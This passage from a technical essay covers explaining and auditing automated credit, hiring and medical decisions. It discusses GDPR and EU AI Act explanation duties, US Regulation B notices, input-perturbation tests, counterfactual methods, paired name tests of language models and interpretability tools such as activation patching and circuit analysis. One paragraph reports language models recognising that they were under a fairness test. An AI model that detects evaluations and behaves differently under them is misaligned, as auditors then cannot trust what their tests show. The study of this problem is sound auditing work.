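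The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain fully automated decisions. The leading ruling is the Court of Justice's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22. A mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found she was not creditworthy enough. The agency told her it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". The information it supplied also suggested her credit standing was very good, contradicting the refusal.

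The Court held that she had a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The explanation has to be concise and intelligible, and let her understand which of her personal data the system used. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step is not enough. The company must explain its model even if the model is complicated.

The ruling also permits a counterfactual answer, without requiring one in every case. The Austrian court "could" find it sufficient, for profiling of this kind, to tell the customer how far a variation in her personal data would have led to a different result. The Court of Justice's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), similarly says that such information "could in particular be appropriate".

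A company that chooses this route has to answer the kind of question that SHAP and Integrated Gradients cannot settle in general. If the lender has checked the result, it can tell the refused loan applicant, "With an income of 32,000 you would have reached the cut-off." The applicant cannot learn this from an attribution such as "income: −12". The Court refers to variation in the data, which most naturally means changing an entry in the model's input while holding the others fixed.

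The court said that a formula alone fails the test, and it quoted guidance that companies need not necessarily disclose the full algorithm. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) nevertheless summarises the ruling as requiring detailed information on "the data and formulas". A company that followed this summary literally could send the customer a formula and still breach the duty to give an intelligible explanation.

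The Court gave less support to people who want to verify an explanation. It did not adopt as a minimum the list of disclosures that an expert in the Austrian case had proposed. The list included the formula, the value assigned to the customer for each factor, and the ranges of data that receive the same value. It also included scores produced by the same rule in the six months before and after the customer's, so that she could check the other disclosures.

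But the EU Court of Justice did rule that a company claiming trade secrecy must give the disputed information to the supervisory authority or court, which then decides how much the customer may see. It also rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied access when a trade secret was at stake. An authority may therefore be able to check an explanation against material that the customer never receives.

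### Articles 13 and 86 of the EU AI Act

The AI Act contains two relevant duties for high-risk systems, which include many that assess creditworthiness. Under Article 13, the provider of a system must give the deployer, such as a bank, instructions and make the system transparent enough for the deployer to interpret its output and use it appropriately. Article 13 does not prescribe an explainer or require a counterfactual answer for each applicant.

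Caraker and colleagues argue that providers should disclose unstable feature rankings under Article 13, as a known and foreseeable circumstance that may create risks to fundamental rights. Their argument is plausible if the deployer uses those rankings to explain decisions. It is less clear for a ranking that changes only when the provider retrains the model, because each version might still have an accurate explanation.

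Article 86 gives an affected person the right to ask the deployer for a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI system's role in the decision and of the decision's main elements. This right covers decisions in which a human takes part, whereas the GDPR's rule covers only fully automated ones, according to Agent Liability EU's guide for deployers, *EU AI Act Article 86*. "Main elements" does not obviously include a counterfactual. A bank could probably comply by naming the main factors and describing how its staff used the score, although a court might expect more.

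Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right. A person facing a fully automated refusal may therefore have to rely on the GDPR first, although the guide calls the two rights cumulative.

In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the main requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 13, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. For the systems listed in Annex III of the Act, these requirements now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. The law firm Cobalt names creditworthiness assessment among the uses affected, so in December 2026 Article 13 does not yet bind a lender.

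The start date for Article 86 is harder to determine. The Omnibus did not amend the article, and it is not among the exceptions in Article 113, which sets the Act's dates. This suggests that it has applied since the general date of 2 August 2026.

But the amended Article 111 exempts operators of high-risk systems put into service before the high-risk rules start to apply, unless the design later changes significantly. If those rules start to apply to credit models in December 2027, every such model in use today is exempt. The rules that define a high-risk system have also been postponed. An auditor should therefore get legal advice on this point before writing in December 2026 that a lender has breached Article 86.

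### Adverse action notices under Regulation B

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles applicants who are refused credit to a statement of reasons. Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires the statement to be specific and to give the principal reasons. Telling applicants only that they failed to reach the qualifying score is not enough.

Under the regulation's official commentary, the reasons a lender gives must accurately describe factors it actually considered or scored, and the lender may not leave out a principal reason. The lender does not have to give counterfactual advice or describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant. For example, it can write "length of residence" without saying that the residence was too short.

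For credit scoring systems, the commentary describes two ways of choosing the reasons. The lender can find the factors on which the applicant's points fell furthest below the average, either for all applicants or for those whose total was at or slightly above the passing score. It may also use another method that gives substantially similar results.

In an additive model, both calculations give SHAP values with a stated baseline, because each subtracts a comparison group's average points for a factor from the applicant's points for that factor. A lender that ranked Model A's negative SHAP values would be doing what the commentary describes.

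The choice of group can still change the order. Suppose that people just above the cut-off average 62 points under Model A because most of them also have high debt. Relative to last year's applicants, their debt contributes −14 points on average, their income −2 and their years at address −3. The refused applicant's attributions against this group are then:

| Factor | Compared with all applicants | Compared with those just above the cut-off |
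|---|---|---|
| Existing debt | −20 | −6 |
| Income | −12 | −10 |
| Years at current address | +3 | +6 |
| Total | −29 | −10 |

Debt ranks first in one comparison and income ranks first in the other, and the commentary accepts both. The second is closer to what a refused applicant probably wants to know, because it compares her with applicants who were narrowly approved. Neither comparison shows which change would have got her the loan.

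Caraker and colleagues object that retraining can change which reason comes first, but Regulation B asks only about the system that refused this applicant.

### The defence of attributions as disclosure

The commentary suggests a reasonable defence of attributions. The law often requires only the main factors, and an attribution can identify them briefly for a particular person. An applicant who learns that debt counted against her can check whether the lender has the right figure for her debt, without inferring anything about slopes or small changes. A formula would be less useful to her, and the Court of Justice has ruled that a formula alone is insufficient.

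Bordt and colleagues point out that each counterfactual explanation applies only to a single case. An applicant who is told "An income of 32,000 would have been enough" learns nothing about a mistake in her debt record, and an auditor learns little about other applicants.

The defence is strongest for additive scorecards, where the attribution is a difference in points that the model awarded. When factors interact, a factor no longer has its own points, and the lender has to show that its ranking still identifies the principal reasons. Under Model B, a notice based on the woman's SHAP values would list debt and income but not sex, because the attribution for sex is zero. Yet the lender would have approved a man with the same income, debt and years at his address.

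## Testing the model directly by changing its inputs

Changing one entry and running Model B again revealed an effect of sex that did not appear in the refused woman's attributions. This test needs only black-box access, and the auditor doesn't have to choose an explainer or a baseline. One extra run is enough for a yes-or-no entry if the model always gives the same output for the same input. A feature like income has too many possible values to try them all, so the auditor must sample. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate how many runs that takes.

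### How many runs one feature needs

Suppose the auditor wants to know whether any income within a certain range would raise an applicant's score by at least ε. The null hypothesis is that no income in the range raises the score at all, and the alternative is that at least one raises it by ε or more. The auditor picks n incomes at random from the range, runs the model on each with the applicant's other inputs unchanged, and rejects the null hypothesis if any output is higher than the applicant's actual score.

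Theorem 5.1 assumes that the output changes at a rate of at most L as the feature changes. If δ is the full width of the range (rather than the distance on either side, as before), then

Specificity = 1

Sensitivity = 1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

Specificity is 1 because the auditor rejects only after finding an income that raises the score, which cannot happen if the null hypothesis is true. For the sensitivity, suppose some income raises the score by ε. Since the slope is at most L, the score stays above 0 for a distance of ε/L on either side of that income. A random income falls in this stretch with probability 2ε/(Lδ), and the second formula gives the probability that at least one of n incomes does. (The paper's main text puts the rejection threshold at ε, but its appendix uses 0, which is what this argument needs.)

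With L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, each run has a 40% chance of landing in the stretch. Five runs all miss it with probability 0.6⁵, or about 8%, so the sensitivity is about 92%. Sensitivity and specificity then sum to 1.92, whereas no test based on SHAP or Integrated Gradients can guarantee a sum above 1.

The 92% chance applies only if the whole stretch lies inside the range. If only the highest incomes in the range raise the score, half the stretch may lie outside the range, and five random runs are guaranteed only a 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%, chance of detecting the effect. Spacing the runs evenly avoids this problem. With three runs, at one-sixth, one-half and five-sixths of the way across the range, every income is within 0.0084 of a tested one. This is less than ε/L = 0.01, so the three runs are certain to detect the effect.

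### Several features at once

Testing ten features separately, with five random runs each, takes only 50 runs. But this can miss features whose effect appears only when they are changed together. For example, an applicant with both a guarantor and collateral might keep the same score after losing either one, but not after losing both. An auditor who never removes both would conclude that neither matters.

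To cover every combination, the auditor has to vary all ten features together. The part of the range that reveals an effect is then a small ten-dimensional box. If L limits the change in output relative to the largest change in any one feature, a random run lands in the box with probability 0.4¹⁰, or about 1 in 10,000. By this formula, the auditor needs about 22,000 runs to reach a sensitivity of 90%.

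Allowing for effects at the edges makes the task even harder. Each feature's range has room for two full stretches and a half stretch at one end, so ten features give 3¹⁰ = 59,049 separate boxes. A model might raise the score in only one box, and each run checks only one. A test that never raises a false alarm therefore needs about 53,000 runs to guarantee a 90% chance of finding the effect, however the auditor chooses them. A grid with three values per feature takes 59,049 runs and is certain to find it.

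Each additional feature triples the size of the grid, which reaches about 3.5 billion points for 20 features. Bilodeau and colleagues also prove a lower bound close to their formula, so exponential growth is unavoidable without further knowledge of the model. In practice, an auditor has to decide in advance which combinations to test.

### What the guarantee takes for granted

Auditors rarely know L. *Fitting Is Not Enough* (2026), a study of heavily compressed language models, describes estimating L accurately as highly challenging and notes that estimated bounds grow exponentially with a network's depth. Transformers, the design behind most language models, may have no finite L. *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers* (2026) points out that dot-product self-attention, a standard transformer component, has no overall limit on its rate of change when its inputs are unbounded.

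Developers can build a limit into the model, but doing so can reduce its accuracy. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (Newhouse and Hess, 2025) reports that a transformer with 145 million parameters and a proven limit below 10 reached 21% accuracy on internet text. Matching an ordinary model's 39.4% required a proven limit of 10²⁶⁴. The true maximum slope may be far lower, but the guarantee must rely on a proven limit. In the example above, L = 10 would raise the number of random runs needed for 90% sensitivity to 57, while L = 10²⁶⁴ would make the guarantee useless.

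Decision trees have no finite L either, because their output jumps. But an auditor who can read the thresholds doesn't need one, because the output is constant between thresholds, so one run per interval covers a feature completely.

Without L or the thresholds, the auditor can still make a weaker claim. If 300 incomes chosen at random from the range all leave the decision unchanged, the auditor can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of incomes in the range would change it, though those few might include the applicant's best option.

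The claim also covers only the range that the auditor chose. A test of pay rises up to 5% provides no evidence about a rise of 20%. A wider range, however, may include impossible cases, such as a 25-year-old who has spent 30 years at their current address. If the score changes in such a case, the finding is correct about the model but does not describe how it treats any real applicant. Before drawing conclusions about applicants, the auditor should therefore check that similar combinations of values appear in the lender's records.

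### Searching for a changed input

Counterfactual explanation methods also run the model on changed inputs, but they start from the desired decision and search for an input close to the original that produces it. Most measure closeness by the size of the changes or the number of features changed.

An auditor can check a counterfactual by running the model on the changed input and confirming that the decision differs. If only the entry for sex was changed, this proves that this decision depends on sex, and no further statistics are necessary. If several entries were changed, it proves only that changing them together was enough to change the decision.

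That difference matters because search methods often change more than they need to. In *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations*, Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva (2026) compared three such methods on 3,755 predictions from 21 datasets, which had about 27 features on average. On tree-based models, DiCE changed an average of 2.3 features and Growing Spheres changed 3.5. Wachter and colleagues' optimisation method changed 20.6, although changing about two would have been enough. It also found no valid counterfactual for 8% of the predictions, even though one existed for every prediction, so a failed search doesn't prove that no change would work.

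There is usually more than one nearest counterfactual. Ignatiev and colleagues tried to list every input that reversed a tree-based model's decision with the fewest changed features. Where they could complete the list within five minutes, the median list had 19 inputs and the longest had 17,697.

A single example also doesn't show what happens if something else changes. Suppose a lender approves anyone who owns property, or who has both a permanent job and a guarantor. It refuses an applicant who has only a permanent job. Adding a guarantor would reverse the decision, but not if the applicant lost the job before reapplying.

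Ignatiev and colleagues propose explanations that state such conditions. Here, the explanation would be "With a guarantor, you will be approved as long as you keep your permanent job, whether or not you own property." Their algorithm proves that the statement holds for every input it covers, using the model's structure rather than sampled runs. This took an average of 2.1 seconds for the tree-based models and 0.3 seconds for small neural networks. But the explanations for neural networks included an average of about 23 features, mostly as conditions that had to stay the same, so an applicant might find them hard to use.

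### Changing only a name

Paired tests for discrimination change only a protected attribute, or something that signals it, and compare the two outputs. Economists developed the method to study employers. Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent fictitious résumés to employers in Boston and Chicago and found that résumés with White-sounding names received 50% more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names.

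In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) applied this design to 14 language models. For each of 6,006 real US job postings, they wrote four pairs of candidate profiles, with only the names differing within a pair. Each model had to answer "yes" or "no" to whether a candidate should advance to a phone screen.

GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model from 2023, advanced only the White-named candidate in 953 pairs and only the Black-named candidate in 443. The difference, 510 of 24,024 pairs, is 2.12 percentage points. Gao and colleagues tested the gap with McNemar's test, which uses only the pairs where the two decisions differed. If the model favoured neither group, these pairs should split about evenly, and a split of 953 to 443 would be extremely unlikely. None of the 13 later models significantly favoured White names. Nine significantly favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 points, although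 two of these results would not remain significant after correcting for testing 14 models.

The other four showed no significant gap, but the name may still have changed some of their decisions. In every later model, the two candidates received different decisions in at least 547 pairs, or 2.3%. Changes in opposite directions can cancel in the average, just as the two effects of sex cancelled in the refused woman's SHAP value. An auditor could report that these four models showed no detectable average preference, but not that their decisions were independent of the name.

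Some of the 547 differences may be noise, however, because language models can give different answers when someone runs the same prompt twice, even at settings meant to prevent this. A single changed output then no longer proves that the feature had an effect, and the specificity of 1 in Theorem 5.1 no longer holds. The auditor has to repeat the unchanged prompt to measure how often the answer changes by itself. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, cite measurements by Bellibatlu and colleagues in which a clinical agent changed its action in 8.7% of repeated pairs, so if changing a patient's race altered 8% of that agent's actions, the auditor would have no evidence that race mattered.

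### When a paired test finds nothing

Young and Matthews gave language models descriptions of patients in pain. They varied the patient's race and sex, either by stating them or by changing the name, and compared each version with one describing a White man, using the same case and random seed. Their larger study tested 24 configurations of 17 models, and none of the 1,386 comparisons remained significant after correction for the number of tests.

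How much this null result rules out depends on the outcome measured. For ratings of pain on a scale from 0 to 10, the data exclude any average difference of more than one point. For decisions to prescribe opioids, the smaller study of four models could not exclude differences of about 20 percentage points. The second result is compatible with a serious disparity, so an auditor who reported both as "no bias found" would mislead the reader.

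The results also apply only to the configurations tested. The share of responses that gave the reference patient a high opioid dose ranged from 6% to 93% across configurations. An audit of a model with its step-by-step reasoning switched off may therefore reveal little about the same model with reasoning switched on.

Auditors can find out what a test is able to detect by planting a disparity of known size. Vohra and Ravikiran did this in *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026), an audit of hiring, lending and medical triage in which five models judged applications that differed only in the applicant's name. None of the 36 planned comparisons was statistically significant after correction. When they planted a disparity of 0.50 in the triage rankings, they recovered 0.48, but they could not distinguish planted disparities of 0.05 and 0.10 from zero. The audit would therefore have detected a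 large bias in triage but could have missed a small one.

Models can also recognise that they are being tested. When Vohra and Ravikiran showed models four identical applications under different names, the models ranked them equal every time. The models were then asked an open question about the purpose of the request, and 89% of their answers described a test of fairness or bias. The equal rankings do not necessarily mean that the models were hiding a preference, since they also gave equal ranks to applications that differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood. But a test with identical applications cannot show how models rank applicants who differ in quality. When the applications varied in quality, with names balanced across quality levels, only 2% of answers mentioned a fairness test. Auditors should prefer this design because models are less likely to recognise it as a test and it is closer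 to real use.

Even a precise finding that changing a name has no effect may not hold for other signals of the same attribute. Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, sent three models 14.8 million prompts asking for medical, salary and legal advice. They signalled the user's race through a name, a dialect, earlier conversations or an explicit statement. In eight of the nine combinations of model and task, at least two signals produced differences in opposite directions.

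Names were often too weak a signal of race. Depending on the list of names, GPT-5.2 identified users with distinctively Black names as Black only 9% to 36% of the time, compared with 99% when the prompt stated their race. A model that doesn't associate a name with a group can pass the name test and still treat the group differently when something else reveals the user's membership. Dialect affected OLMo-2's answers even though the model never identified a user as Black from dialect. Its answers differed more between dialects than those of the other models.

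### Proxies

A paired test changes one attribute and holds everything else fixed, including any proxies for that attribute. It therefore cannot detect a model that relies only on a proxy, like the one that scored people by district in the two-district town.

Removing a protected attribute from the input doesn't remove its proxies. For *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) made 4,000 versions of 100 anonymised résumés for jobs in Singapore, varying only details such as languages, volunteering and hobbies. The 18 models tested could infer ethnicity and gender from these details with high accuracy. Languages revealed ethnicity, while hobbies and activities revealed gender. The models also tended to favour details associated with Chinese and Caucasian men.

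However, a model may be able to infer an attribute without using it. In *Beyond the Name*, Chen and Xiao (2026) kept the languages identical across 620 résumés written for jobs in Sydney and varied only the description of activities and interests. Nine models still identified the intended ethnic background 76% of the time on average. But when the models scored the résumés out of 100, any consistent difference between minority and Anglo candidates was below 0.13 points.

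Chen and Xiao also found that the audit itself could produce apparent discrimination. When models had to pick one of two résumés, the selection rate for minority candidates appeared to be 0.39 times that of Anglo candidates. The disparity disappeared when models could declare a tie, which most did in at least 94% of comparisons. When forced to choose between résumés that did not really differ, models had mostly picked whichever came first.

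To test whether a model uses a proxy, the auditor has to change the proxy itself, for instance by replacing one district with another. This works only for proxies the auditor has thought of, and a model can combine several weak ones. The auditor should therefore also compare decisions for real applicants from each group. This comparison can reveal a disparity whichever inputs produce it, but it cannot show whether the disparity comes from a proxy or from a legitimate difference such as income.

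### What a changed input does not show about the world

All of these tests change only the model's inputs, so they do not show what the model would decide if a person's attributes had been different in the real world. Changing "female" to "male" on a loan application leaves the applicant's income and work history the same, but if she had been a man, she might have had a different career.

Advice based on a counterfactual can go wrong for the same reason. *Explainable AI needs formalization* extends its criticism of SHAP and similar methods to counterfactual explanations, which can also single out variables unrelated to the outcome. If a diagnostic model subtracts a noise reading, as in the earlier example with two sensors, changing that reading could reverse the diagnosis without making the patient healthier.

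Changing inputs may not even show why the model refused someone. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues, 2026) describes a fictional bank that rejects all women and checks credit scores only for men. Alice has bad credit, but the bank refuses her because she is a woman. Changing only her sex would not reverse the refusal, because a man with bad credit would fail the check. Changing only her credit score would not reverse it either, because the bank doesn't check women's scores.

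Testing both changes together would show that the bank approves men with good credit and nobody else. This would expose the discrimination, but it wouldn't explain why the bank rejected Alice. A bank that checked credit first, then rejected the women who passed, would make the same decisions. At that bank, Alice would have failed on her credit score before the bank considered her sex. No number of runs can distinguish the two banks, because they differ only in the steps between input and decision.

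## What causal interventions inside the model can establish

An auditor who could see inside the two fictional banks could tell them apart with one test. The auditor overrides the sex check so that Alice passes it, then watches the credit check. At the bank that checks sex first, the override triggers a credit check that would not otherwise have run. At the other bank, Alice has already failed on credit, so the override changes nothing.

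An intervention sets a value inside the system and observes the effect. In a neural network, these values are activations, the numbers that each layer computes and passes on. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) built two small networks, one with feedback loops and one without, that have the same output probabilities for every input at the moment the tester reads them. No number of input–output tests can therefore tell them apart. If the tester also records one internal unit, about 17 trials are enough to expect odds of 20 to 1 in favour of the right network. Recording all four units reduces this to about four trials.

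Interventions inside the model can therefore provide evidence that an auditor cannot get by changing the inputs. It is harder to say how much the auditor can infer from an observed effect about how the model works.

### Activation patching

The most common intervention on language models is activation patching, which copies an activation from one run of the model into another. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, describe it as three runs. Suppose the model should complete "Anna and Ben went to the shop. Ben gave the keys to" with "Anna".

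1. In the clean run, the model processes this sentence, and the researcher stores all its activations.
2. In the corrupt run, the model processes a version without the relevant signal, such as one in which Anna gives the keys. The right answer is now "Ben".
3. In the patched run, the model processes one of the two sentences again, but the researcher replaces the activation of one component with its stored value from the other run. The later layers then compute their activations as usual.

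The component might be an attention head, which moves information between words, or a single neuron. The effect of the patch is

Effect = M(patched run) − M(same sentence without the patch)

where M is a score such as the model's preference for "Anna" over "Ben". If M is 3 in the clean run and 1 after the patch, the effect is −2.

The direction of the copying matters. Suppose a lender's network has one unit that detects a guarantor and another that detects collateral. The clean input is an applicant with both, and the corrupt input is an applicant with neither. Patching only the guarantor unit gives these results:

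| The later layers approve if | Corrupt value copied into clean run | Clean value copied into corrupt run |
|---|---|---|
| Either unit is on | Still approved | Approved |
| Both units are on | Refused | Still refused |

Copying a corrupt value into the clean run tests whether a component is necessary, and copying a clean value into the corrupt run tests whether it is sufficient. In the first network, the guarantor unit is sufficient but not necessary, so an auditor who tested only for necessity would miss its role.

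### Ablation and the choice of replacement

Ablation removes a component's contribution by replacing its activation with zero, its average over many inputs, or its value on another input (resampling). The choice of replacement resembles the choice of a baseline for an attribution and can matter just as much.

In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) tested a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, on ten questions about capital cities, each with two options. Yavuz selected 12 neurons and set them to zero, which reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27%. Zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. Zeroing the selected neurons had a similar effect on ten new questions as on the original ten.

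Setting the components' activations to zero disrupted the model's answers, but replacing them with activations from other capital questions changed almost nothing. The activations were nearly the same for every question, so they could hardly have carried information about a particular city. Setting them to zero had removed a constant signal that the model's answers depended on.

Both results are correct. A single intervention establishes that a particular change had a particular effect on the inputs tested. Here, setting the 12 neurons to zero lowered the preference for the right answer by 27% on ten questions. The claim that these neurons store the capitals is an interpretation of that result, and the second test counts against it.

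### Attribution as a shortcut to patching

Patching every component of a large model takes one extra run per component for every prompt. Researchers therefore often estimate the effects with attribution patching, which multiplies the gradient of the score by the change in the activation. If a is the activation and a + δ is its replacement, then

Exact effect = M(a + δ) − M(a)

Estimate = ∇M(a) · δ

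The estimate assumes that the score keeps changing at its initial rate. Suppose the score is M(a) = a² and the patch moves a from 1 to −1. The slope at 1 is 2 and a changes by −2, so the estimate is −4. The exact effect is 0, because 1² and (−1)² are equal.

*When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) gives the error as ½δᵀHδ plus a smaller remainder, where H contains the second derivatives of M. In the example, this term is ½ × 2 × (−2)² = 4, which corrects the estimate exactly. Zhang and Wang measured the error for the five components with the largest true effects in each of 14 combinations of model and task. It averaged 15% to 22% of the range of true effects on tasks like the one with Anna and Ben, and 42% to 69% on factual recall.

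Such errors can hide an important component. One attention head in GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, ranked seventh by exact patching but 27th by the estimate, which understated its effect by a factor of 4.4.

Zhang and Wang also propose a warning score, the size of the error term divided by the size of the estimate. In one model, flagging estimates with a score above 0.3 caught 89% of those that were off by more than half, but only 36% of the flagged estimates were that far off. Adding the error term to the estimate usually helped, but for one model and task it raised the error from 22% to 47%, because the patch was too large for the approximation. The correction takes one forward and two backward passes per component, while patching takes one forward pass, so an auditor with a short list of components is better off running the patches.

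For longer lists, a few exact measurements can improve the remaining estimates. In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) observed that on a single prompt, the estimates for many components are wrong in the same direction. They patched a sample of neurons, took the median error and shifted all the unmeasured estimates by that amount. On a model with 9 billion parameters, this reduced the average error by 17% to 26% compared with spending the same computing time on patching the neurons with the largest estimates.

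An auditor can use attributions this way because the question is fixed in advance and has an answer the auditor can measure. The auditor can check an estimate of a patching effect by running the patch, whereas a SHAP value for income comes with no experiment that could show it to be a wrong answer to the auditor's question.

### Circuits and causal abstraction

Researchers usually want to know how the components work together, not just what effects they have. They describe this in two main ways.

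A circuit is a subset of a network's components and the connections between them that can produce a given behaviour. To test a circuit, researchers ablate everything outside it and compare its outputs with the full model's. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) defines circuit error as the share of inputs on which the two outputs differ. Researchers must then interpret what each part of the circuit computes.

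Causal abstraction starts with a proposed algorithm. The researcher then looks for activations in the network that behave like the algorithm's intermediate variables under intervention. Suppose a network receives two pairs of symbols and must output "true" if the symbols are equal in both pairs or in neither. One algorithm checks whether the symbols in the first pair are equal, does the same for the second pair, and then checks whether the two results agree.

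For the input A, A, B, C, the first pair is equal and the second is not, so the answer is "no". For D, E, F, F, the first pair is unequal. If the algorithm runs on A, A, B, C but uses the first pair's result from D, E, F, F, both results are "unequal" and the answer becomes "yes". The researcher makes the same swap in the network, copying only the activations that supposedly hold the first pair's result. The network passes this trial if its answer also becomes "yes".

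Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such trials in which the network and the algorithm produce the same output. Information is often spread over many neurons, so researchers first apply an alignment map, an invertible function that re-expresses a layer's activations in new coordinates. They then swap some of those coordinates and convert the result back into activations. They usually restrict the map to rotations or other linear functions and train it to maximize the accuracy.

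### Many explanations of one small network

Méloux and colleagues tested whether these criteria single out one explanation. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to try every possible circuit.

The search found 85 circuits that made no errors. An interpretation treated a circuit's neurons as logic gates, and it was valid if every gate's value followed correctly from the gates before it. On average, each circuit had about 536 valid interpretations.

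One neuron can have several interpretations. If its activation is the sum of two binary inputs, it can be 0, 1 or 2. The neuron computes "or" if we count activations above 0.5 as true, and "and" if we count only those above 1.5. The rest of the circuit rules out some combinations of interpretations but leaves many others.

Starting from algorithms gave a similar result. XOR can be computed as "at least one input, but not both" or as "the first without the second, or the second without the first", and these algorithms have different intermediate steps. Méloux and colleagues found perfect alignments for both algorithms they tried on this network, with 159 different mappings between the algorithms and the neurons.

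The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, and no network had exactly one interpretation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number but did not make the interpretation unique.

These are toy networks, and a network trained on varied data might allow fewer alternative explanations. As a partial check, the researchers trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, searched its last few layers, and found 3,209 valid circuits. They also considered preferring the simplest explanation, but this did not single one out, and they doubt that an entirely different explanation should be rejected for having one extra node.

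### Circuits in language models

Language models are too large for anyone to try every circuit, but researchers can search for alternatives. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained a search method to find one circuit in GPT-2 for the task with two names, then another that reused as few of its connections as possible. Each circuit had to do the task with all other connections set to zero. The circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections and shared only 96, yet both chose the right name every time. The researchers also found a circuit with only three connections, and after removing any one of them, they could still find another good circuit.

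However, a circuit's ability to perform the task alone does not prove that the model relies on it in normal use. More than 90% of the second circuit's connections lie outside the first, so removing the first leaves most of the second intact. Yet when the researchers removed the first circuit and kept everything else, the model chose the right name only 46% of the time. Either the few shared connections are vital, or the remaining connections outside the second circuit interfere with it. Chen and colleagues conclude that each circuit is causally relevant but that neither is *the* mechanism.

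Different circuits may also be different samples of the same mechanism. Makou and colleagues extracted 75 circuits from five language models for a simple copying task, varying only how common the copied words were. Connections found only for one group of words also helped with the others, even though the circuits looked specialised and were larger for rarer words. In the four larger models, the connections shared by most groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

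To check that their tests could detect a real difference, the researchers trained small models on a task with two rules that relied on different components. In these models, the circuits differed in function as well as structure. An auditor who finds different circuits for two groups of applicants should therefore test each circuit on the other group before reporting that the model processes the groups differently.

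### A statement for the regulator

Annex IV of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to document the system's "general logic". Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, asks whether two competent analysts using circuits to document this logic would file the same statement.

Mahale varied seven choices that an analyst has to make, such as the search method, the type of ablation and the measure of success, using only options from published software. Combining the options gave 15,840 ways to analyse the two-names task in GPT-2, of which 7,561 produced a circuit. A fixed program turned each circuit into a statement about which layers were mainly responsible for the behaviour and how widely it was spread.

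Two analyses chosen at random led to different statements 73% of the time. The most common statement, produced by 41% of the analyses, was that the behaviour came from a widely distributed circuit in the early layers. The next, produced by 28%, was that it came from a sparse circuit in the late layers. Mahale proposes that a statement is fit to file only if at least 80% of defensible analyses produce it, even at the most lenient tolerance.

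Even when everyone had to use the same measure of success, 59% of pairs still conflicted. The figure fell to 27% when Mahale compared only circuits of equal size and left size out of the statement. Random circuits of the same sizes conflicted 38% of the time, so the real circuits did contain some information.

The 73% conflict rate overstates the problem for a careful auditor. A third of the analyses produced circuits with only ten connections, and the smallest circuits were right about half the time, no better than guessing. An auditor who required a circuit to reproduce the model's behaviour would have rejected them. But larger circuits also conflicted, in 51% of pairs of circuits with 1,000 connections and 57% of pairs with 2,000.

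Mahale also argues that the circuits were not interchangeable versions of one mechanism, because whether one circuit succeeded on an example was almost unrelated to whether another did. The argument is weaker for the most accurate circuits, which were right about 95% of the time and agreed on 92% of examples, because they differed only in where their rare errors fell.

The study covers one model and one task, and the link to the law is Mahale's own. Describing a system's "general logic" does not obviously require naming the layers responsible. But a provider that names them should report how many reasonable analyses agree on them.

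### Which neurons changed the answer

The company Goodfire demonstrated a group intervention on a large language model that had correctly answered "Scar" to a riddle about the film *The Lion King*. After Goodfire removed 18 neurons, the model answered "Simba", whereas removing 18 random neurons left the answer unchanged.

Yavuz tested how much such a demonstration shows, using groups of 12 neurons in three smaller models. In one example, the question was who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*. When Yavuz copied in the neurons' activations from a run on a simpler question, who the main character is, the model's preferred answer switched from "Scar" to "Simba". Across all the questions, such patches switched the preferred answer in 28 of 32 cases, while patching random neurons never switched it.

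A group of 12 neurons has 4,096 subsets, so Yavuz could test them all. For the *Lion King* question, four neurons were enough to switch the answer in one model, seven in another and eight in the third. In 17 of the 28 successful cases, two subsets with no neurons in common could each switch the answer. This happened more often when the model only slightly preferred the right answer, although Yavuz chose the cutoff for a slight preference after seeing some of the data.

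The groups had similar effects when the questions were reworded, but much weaker effects on other questions. Yavuz still does not claim that the groups store only the intermediate answer, such as "Simba". Copying in activations from an unrelated question also greatly reduced the preference for the right answer, so part of the effect was general disruption.

### Maps that fit any network

Causal abstraction seems stricter than finding a circuit, because the network has to respond correctly to many swaps. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that this strictness depends on limiting the alignment map. Their Theorem 1 concerns any network and any algorithm for the same task, under five assumptions:

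- The possible inputs are countable, as texts and digital images are.
- Different inputs produce different activations in every layer.
- In every layer, each possible output has some activation that would produce it.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's steps.
- The network solves the task.

If the map can be any invertible function, some map aligns the algorithm with the network perfectly for all swaps between values that real inputs produce.

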